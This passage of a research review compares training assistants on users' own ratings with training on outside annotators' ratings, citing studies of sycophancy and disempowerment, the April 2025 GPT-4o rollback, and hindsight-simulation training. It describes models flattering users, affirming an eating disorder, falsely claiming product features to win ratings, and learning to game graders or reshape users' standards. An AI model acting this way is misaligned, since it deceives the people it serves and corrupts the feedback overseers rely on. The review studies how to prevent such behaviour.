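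Rehani and colleagues suggest that outsiders may notice flattery more readily than the person being flattered. They did not test this, since nobody in their studies rated their own conversation. Outsiders seem able to recognise uncritical agreement when asked about it in a questionnaire, but a developer who wants them to penalise it may have to ask for that explicitly.

### A classifier that reads Claude conversations

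Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that might weaken users' control over their own lives. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values. A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. An assistant creates this potential when it confirms a user's delusion, passes moral judgement on her partner or writes her messages to him, whether or not harm follows.

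The researchers applied the definition to 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One model removed irrelevant conversations, such as routine technical work, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, and severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development.

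Sharma and colleagues then applied the same classifier to more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the overall baseline. The pattern held across subjects, so it did not arise simply because people rate personal chats more favorably than technical ones.

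The results differed when the transcript contained signs that harm had actually occurred. Approval was still above the baseline when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below it when they had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own. Some users sent messages the assistant had written for them, then told it, "it wasn't me". This suggests that users' ratings can reflect a harm they recognise but not one they mistake for an insight. The low ratings are not very surprising, though, because the classifier often identified those cases by the user's expressions of regret.

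The main comparison has several weaknesses. Each thumb applied to a whole conversation, so it is unclear which reply earned it, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious one. People who rate are also a small and unusual group. Suppose that a share $p$ of users are pleased, that pleased users press a thumb with probability $s_+$, and that displeased users do so with probability $s_-$. The share of thumbs that point up is

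$$\frac{p\,s_+}{p\,s_+ + (1-p)\,s_-}$$

If 60 percent of users are pleased and everyone is equally likely to rate, 60 percent of ratings will be thumbs-up. If pleased users are twice as likely to rate as displeased ones, the share rises to 75 percent. Users who are attached to the assistant may be especially keen to press thumbs-up, which would raise the share for flagged conversations even if those users were no more likely than others to be pleased.

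The classifier is itself an outside reader with limited information. More than 95 percent of its grades were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human grade except "severe". The classifier also sometimes misidentified who was in charge, flagging many users as treating the assistant as an authority when they had ordered it to call them "Master". Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise, and note that they studied only single conversations with Claude.

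Users' approval may reflect a real wish to defer. A person who asks an assistant to write a difficult message may know exactly what she is delegating and be glad to have it done. An annotator can see from the log that she delegated, but often can't tell whether she would object on reflection.

### What a preference model did with the same behaviour

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, or reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 3,600 artificial conversations in which a user sought validation or asked what to do, and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each. The researchers then drew samples of various sizes from these replies and kept the one in each sample that the preference model scored highest. Larger samples select more strongly for whatever the preference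 model scores highly.

Selecting more strongly on the preference model's scores barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. Users' thumbs ratings seemed to strongly favour such replies, while the model's scores neither strongly favoured nor discouraged them. Training on scores from an outside judge that neither rewards nor penalises a problem would leave a policy roughly where it began.

The conversations were artificial, and Claude Opus 4.5 was inconsistent in grading whether each reply was disempowering. It sometimes graded identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". A policy trained on these grades could learn to add the phrase without changing the advice.

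### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced a disagreement of this kind when it updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. Before the launch, it ran its usual test on a small share of users and also asked experts to try the model in what it calls "vibe checks", which are meant to catch problems that automated evaluations and user tests miss. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because of the positive results with users.

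Users soon complained that the model was far too agreeable. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI published two posts explaining what had gone wrong. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and paid too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. As a result, the model's replies were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

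In its second post, OpenAI said that the new thumbs signal and the changes released with it had each looked beneficial alone. The company believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* criticised OpenAI for ignoring its expert testers.

OpenAI still described the thumbs signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on InstructGPT, was more doubtful. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes him as saying that using thumbs-up data "at all" is risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. The two views are compatible if complaints are more informative than praise, since a user may press thumbs-up after receiving either good help or a compliment.

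The episode supports caution about quick approval from users, but it is weaker evidence for third-party annotation. The expert testers had used the model themselves, so they were participants too, though they had more experience with earlier models and no personal problem to solve. The public complaints also came largely from users. Part of the disagreement was therefore between first reactions and judgements formed over several days of use, neither of which required an outside reader.

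### A correct warning that the user resents

Suppose the assistant had asked the bookkeeper about her savings, learned that she had enough for two months, and told her not to resign until she had another offer. She says she didn't ask for a lecture and presses thumbs-down, but the contractor gives the assistant's reply the highest rating.

The bookkeeper's rating is authoritative about how the exchange felt to her. It is not evidence that the advice was unsound, but it may still identify a real fault. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked their objective version because it disagreed with them or because of how it did so. If the bookkeeper resents the tone, the assistant could have given the same warning in a way she would have accepted. A contractor who gives full marks because the warning was correct misses this fault, and the warning won't protect her savings if she dismisses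 it in irritation.

If she resents the warning itself, a better tone won't win her approval. Training on her rating would then teach the assistant to stay silent about money, which is what the contractor is there to prevent. Naveed and Fain's discussions show why this could happen even with a polite assistant. People became less confident of their opinion in 13.9 percent of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6 percent with the baseline. Losing confidence is probably unpleasant, but it could also be useful for someone about to give up her income.

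The contractor may also be wrong to think the warning was correct. The bookkeeper may have a husband who earns enough for both of them and has spent a year urging her to leave. She would then be irritated because she knew something that neither the assistant nor the contractor had asked about. Before overruling a resentful user, an annotator needs some reason to think the missing facts would not change the advice.

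### Comfort that looks excessive

A man whose wife died three weeks ago asks an assistant at three in the morning whether he should have noticed her symptoms sooner. Over 20 messages, the assistant repeatedly tells him that he looked after her well and that guilt is common in grief. He thanks it and goes to sleep. A contractor who has spent the day looking for sycophancy finds the log repetitive and uncritical, and gives it a low score of 2.

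The contractor's mistake would be easy to make. In both of Rehani and colleagues' samples, readers who saw more uncritical agreement in a chatbot also saw more empathy in it, with a correlation of 0.34. Annotators following a rulebook that penalises affirmation are therefore likely to penalise comfort too. Sharma and colleagues make an exception for people in acute crisis, for whom they think immediate safety and support should come before empowerment.

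But the widower's gratitude alone doesn't show that the conversation was good for him, because people whose delusions an assistant has confirmed are often grateful too. Even if the comfort helped him that night, it might not be good for him every night. Ibrahim and colleagues' results give some reason to worry that a habit of such conversations could make friends seem less understanding by comparison. A contractor who sees only one log can't tell whether this was the man's first such conversation or his fortieth.

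The contractor can still check what the assistant told the man to comfort him. If it said that no doctor could have caught the illness earlier, it made a medical claim without having seen her records, and he may later learn that the claim was false. Telling him that missing a symptom did not mean he had failed to love her involves no such medical claim. The man is a better judge than the contractor of whether hearing the reassurance 20 times was too much.

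## Arrangements that use both kinds of rater

Developers can give an outside annotator some of what the user knows, or combine the two people's judgements. For example, a contractor who knew how the widower felt the next morning about the conversation could judge it better than one who had only the log. But anything that brings the user's experience into the rating can also bring in the assistant's influence on the user.

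### Showing annotators the user's next message

When annotators rate a single reply, the developer decides whether they also see what the user wrote next. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, tested how much this matters using 100 film recommendations, each from a different conversation. Some crowdworkers saw only the user's request and the reply, while others also saw the user's next message. Three workers in each condition rated every reply from 0 to 100 on four qualities. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, rated the same replies under both conditions. Two experts separately rated how satisfied the user was.

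In the table, the first figure in each cell is without the user's next message and the second is with it.

| Quality | Workers' median score | Agreement among workers (kappa) | Workers' correlation with experts | GPT-3.5's correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 71, 65 | 0.70, 0.57 | 0.56, 0.51 | 0.63, 0.52 |
| Usefulness | 70, 56 | 0.59, 0.56 | 0.55, 0.66 | 0.45, 0.41 |
| Interestingness | 37, 50 | 0.28, 0.22 | 0.31, 0.39 | 0.27, 0.21 |
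| Quality of explanation | 25, 22 | 0.24, 0.28 | 0.44, 0.42 | 0.54, 0.50 |

Workers who saw only the request and the reply rated usefulness much as they rated relevance, because they had little other information. When they also saw the user's next message, from which they could learn that the user had already seen the film or disliked something about it, their usefulness scores fell and moved closer to the experts' ratings. But the workers had instructions to rely on that message when rating usefulness, and the experts were outsiders too, so the result does not show that the workers moved closer to the users' own opinions. GPT-3.5 did not benefit from the message in the same way.

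Siro and colleagues also report that seeing the user's next message helped workers agree about unclear requests. For each quality, they took the half of the replies, roughly 50, on which workers had disagreed most. Once workers saw the message, 18 to 25 of these replies moved into the half with more agreement. But about half would have moved by chance alone, and overall agreement fell for three of the four qualities.

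The message also influenced judgements it should not have affected. Workers were asked how well the reply addressed the request, but they often gave a high relevance score to a film that didn't fit the request if the user had accepted it anyway. GPT-3.5 showed a similar pattern. This matters little for films, but the bookkeeper's thanks could likewise raise a contractor's rating of the advice to resign.

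When annotators see the user's message, the policy can again raise its reward by changing the user's mind. If an annotator's rating rises by a fifth of a point for every point of satisfaction the user expresses, winning the user over with flattery adds a fifth of what it would add to the user's own rating, minus whatever the annotator deducts for the flattery. A developer could limit this by having annotators rate accuracy and relevance before they see the user's message, and usefulness afterward.

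### Reading satisfaction out of logs

A developer can also use a model to find users' reactions in conversations, then train on them. For example, a user who asks "Could you label the y-axis?" shows that the first plot lacked a label, without pressing a feedback button. An earlier method, WildFeedback, built preference data from criticism in people's conversations with ChatGPT. According to *Feedback by Design* (2026), most of its usable material came from short retries and terse follow-ups, and little from detailed criticism.

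*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines two public collections of conversations. People in WildChat shared their conversations in exchange for free access to GPT models, while many in LMSYS-Chat-1M came to test models. The researchers labelled every user message after the first for feedback in about a hundred conversations. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Most of the feedback was negative, broadly defined to include rephrasing a request or asking for missing information.

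Praise was rare and sometimes misleading. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, and users tended to praise models for not refusing improper requests. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many users were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and used praise to encourage it. In WildChat, by contrast, the requests that led to praise were the best written on average, perhaps because users were thanking the model for good answers to demanding questions.

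Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to 20,000 requests at a time and trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate them. They also tried KTO, the method Williams and colleagues had used, directly on the praise and complaints. GPT-4 then scored the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on a sample from WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. These are the results for WildChat data:

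| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Replies rewritten to address the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |

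Using what the complaint said gave the best results on MT-Bench, but on WildBench it did worse than ignoring the complaint. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely. The model that searched for feedback also introduced some of the noise. In a test on fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36 percent of the feedback, and 39 percent of what it flagged was not feedback.

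### Useful complaints that judges miss

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such complaints are more useful than they look, because the models that judge the results often fail to detect the improvement.

The researchers first took good answers to 500 hard questions and had a model introduce a fault into each. In one case, the model deleted a condition from a database command so that it would erase every user's account instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then revised each faulty answer, with and without feedback explaining how to fix it. The researchers repeated this with 1,000 complaints from real conversations, after removing complaints that reflected only personal taste, such as a request for a vegan version from someone who had asked for a pasta recipe. A model judged that 47.9 percent of the complaints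 should apply to everyone who asked the same question.

The last row of the table shows how often a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the revision made with feedback when only that revision fixed the fault.

| | Gemini 3 Flash, damaged answers | Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | Qwen3-8B, damaged answers | Qwen3-8B, real complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed without feedback | 86.3% | 70% | 42.7% | 26% |
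| Fixed with feedback | 95.6% | 89% | 77.9% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the fixed version | 54.6% | 34% | 80.9% | 54% |

Vague feedback also helped. In a smaller sample, telling Qwen3-8B only that its answer was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down conveys, raised its success rate from 49.2 to 59.5 percent. A full explanation raised it to 80.8 percent.

The judge seemed to have trouble with the same faults that models could not find unaided. In one test, Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions. It chose the right revision 87.7 percent of the time when it could also fix the fault without feedback, but 72.2 percent of the time when it could not. This suggests that if a developer relies on a model as the third-party annotator, the model is most likely to miss the value of users' complaints about faults it cannot find itself, which is where those complaints are most useful.

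The results for real complaints are much less certain than those for damaged answers. A model judged whether each revision had fixed the fault, and its verdicts agreed well with a human's on the damaged answers (kappa 0.81) but poorly on the real complaints (0.24). The model checked whether the revision addressed the complaint, which favours revisions written using the complaint. It could also return a tie, which counted as a failure, so 34 percent is not necessarily worse than guessing.

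Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a model on the feedback, though they expect their findings to apply to training. Liu and colleagues' lower WildBench scores could come from a similar blind spot in GPT-4 or from a real loss of attention to instructions. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) offers some evidence that training on user feedback can work. Its method moves a model toward the reply it would have given if it had seen the user's next message, and training this way on WildChat improved results on standard benchmarks.

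Complaints in the logs show some of what users wanted but did not say at first. But treating users' reactions as ratings brings back the problems of participant rating, including the reward for making a user less critical. Training only on complaints removes the reward for winning praise, but it still favours winning users over, since they then don't complain, and it penalises sound warnings that users resent. An annotator who knows enough to recognise complaints that identify no real fault could discard them.

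### Asking again when the consequences are known

A user can also rate the advice after seeing how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*), a way to train on such ratings without waiting for real consequences. A user consults the assistant and makes a decision, a language model simulates the result, and the rater sees it before rating the assistant.

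In the main test, a customer chose among three products and needed one particular feature, such as 8K resolution on a television. Only the assistant could see which products had it. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, simulated the results and supplied the ratings used in training. The researchers measured how well the customer had really done by

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer bought nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product lacked the feature} \\ p_{\min}/p & \text{if the product had the feature} \end{cases}$$

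where $p$ is the price paid and $p_{\min}$ the lowest price of any product with the feature.

When Llama 2 7B was trained on ratings given right after the chat, its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but customers' average utility was −0.71. The assistant had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the rater learned whether the purchase met the requirement before rating, the trained model's average rating was 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18. Utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the assistant's own smaller model simulated the results. According to Liang and colleagues, even an inaccurate simulator helps because its prediction does not depend on what the assistant told the customer, so raising false hopes does not improve the assistant's rating.

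They then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of Llama 3 8B.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants could hardly tell the two versions apart until they learned what they had bought. However, they spent no money of their own, chose from a few prepared questions and finished in about five minutes, so the study shows the value of learning the result but not of letting time pass.

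The rater also needs to see enough of the result. In one failed case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained on hindsight ratings recommended one for $950 as the only suitable model, although another with the same racks cost $770. The customer learned that the racks were adjustable and had no reason to complain. The purchase still scores 0.81 under the formula.

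### What delay can and cannot undo

Suppose the bookkeeper rates the advice $t$ days after the chat. A simple model of her rating is

$$r_t = q_t + m\lambda^t + d$$

Here $q_t$ is how she would rate the advice by her original standard, given what she knows by then. The relief she felt during the chat adds $m$ points at first and fades by a factor $\lambda$ each day, and a lasting change in her outlook adds $d$ points. If the relief halves every day, less than 1 percent of it remains after a week. Waiting also makes $q_t$ more accurate, because she learns how hard it is to find another job, but it does not change $d$.

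Results can correct a false belief only if they contradict it. A buyer who was told that a television shows an 8K picture can see whether it does. But if the assistant has persuaded the bookkeeper that cautious people waste their lives, running out of money may not change her mind, because she may see it as a consequence of being brave. Delayed ratings could even favour this kind of influence, because once they stop rewarding manipulation that wears off, the assistant can gain from manipulating her only by changing her permanently.

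The theory behind the method excludes this problem by assumption. Liang and colleagues prove that if the user values each later step at a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, comparing two policies after $N$ steps gives a result within

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

of the full comparison, where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a range of one point, the possible error falls from 3.1 after 10 steps to 0.05 after 50. But the user's preferences stay the same throughout. If the assistant can change them, a longer wait gives a more accurate measurement by a standard that the assistant may have supplied.

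A developer could show the result to an annotator whose standards were not changed by the conversation. The annotator would learn that the bookkeeper ran out of money in June and could judge this without having adopted the assistant's view of caution. However, he might blame sound advice for a result caused by bad luck. A simulator can reduce that risk by producing many possible results for the same advice, but it would need information about her savings and her manager's plans, whereas in the shopping experiment it had a complete list of the products' features.

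### Requiring both to approve

Another option is to reward a reply only if both the user and an outside annotator approve, so that each can reject replies whose faults the other missed.

| | Annotator approves | Annotator objects |
|---|---|---|
| User approves | Rewarded, including false claims neither can check, risks neither thinks of and prejudices both share | Blocked: obvious flattery, encouragement of a plainly bad plan |
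| User objects | Blocked: instructions that failed, a needlessly humiliating tone, but also a sound warning she resents | Blocked: faults that both can see |

Using the lower of the two ratings as the reward can favor a different reply than averaging them would. Suppose a flattering reply gets 5 from the user and 2 from the annotator, while an honest one gets 3 and 4. Their averages are equal, and any extra weight on the user's rating puts the flattering reply ahead. If the reward is the lower rating, the honest reply wins by 3 to 2, because the user's high rating can't offset the annotator's low one.

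Requiring approval from both the user and an annotator gives more protection against harmful replies when the two make different mistakes. If users approve 70 percent of harmful replies and annotators approve 60 percent, both approve 42 percent when their mistakes are independent. If annotators approve only harmful replies that users also approve, both approve 60 percent, and the user's veto blocks no additional ones. Requiring both approvals also blocks more good replies. If users approve 90 percent of good replies and annotators approve 80 percent, independent judgements would block 28 percent.

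Training also pushes the policy toward harms that pass both checks, much as the policy in Williams and colleagues' filtering experiment switched from falsely confirming bookings to talking users out of them. The bookkeeper's assistant might learn to add "make sure you have some savings" to its advice to resign. The contractor would see that the assistant had mentioned money, and the bookkeeper would not feel lectured, but she would still resign with two months' savings.

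The user's veto also gives the policy an incentive to keep her agreeable. Among replies the annotator accepts, those that please the user still score higher, so changing her standards can increase the policy's later rewards. A developer could reduce this incentive by asking users to report specific failures, such as a step that didn't work, rather than give general approval. An annotator could then check some of those reports.

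### Training the same model on each kind of rating

A limited search found no experiment that trained one copy of a model on participants' ratings and another on third-party ratings of the same conversations, then compared how the two behaved.

The *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) describes an experiment that used both kinds of rater. Researchers trained models to predict ratings, using simulated conversations and the judgements of people who had only observed them. They then tested the predictions against ratings from participants in real conversations. The observers' ratings seemed good enough to train on for intelligence, naturalness and overall quality. But the models only predicted ratings and did not hold conversations, so the experiment could not show whether training an assistant on either kind of rating would lead it to flatter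 or mislead.

Han and colleagues trained conversational models, with a baseline that used annotators' judgements but not users' hearts. Adding hearts to the training led to more hearts from users and more goodbyes. The comparison shows what users' reactions can add to annotators' ratings, but no version was trained on hearts alone. Annotators also compared pairs of replies, while users marked single replies, so the form of the rating changed along with the rater.

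A direct comparison would have users and annotators answer the same question about the same conversations, after the same delay. Researchers would fit one reward model to the users' ratings and another to an equal number of annotators' ratings, then train a copy of the assistant on each. They would need to repeat the cycle with the same users so that persistent state could affect the later ratings. To avoid favouring either copy, they would have to judge both by something neither group had rated, such as whether the assistant's claims were true or how users' decisions had turned out months later.
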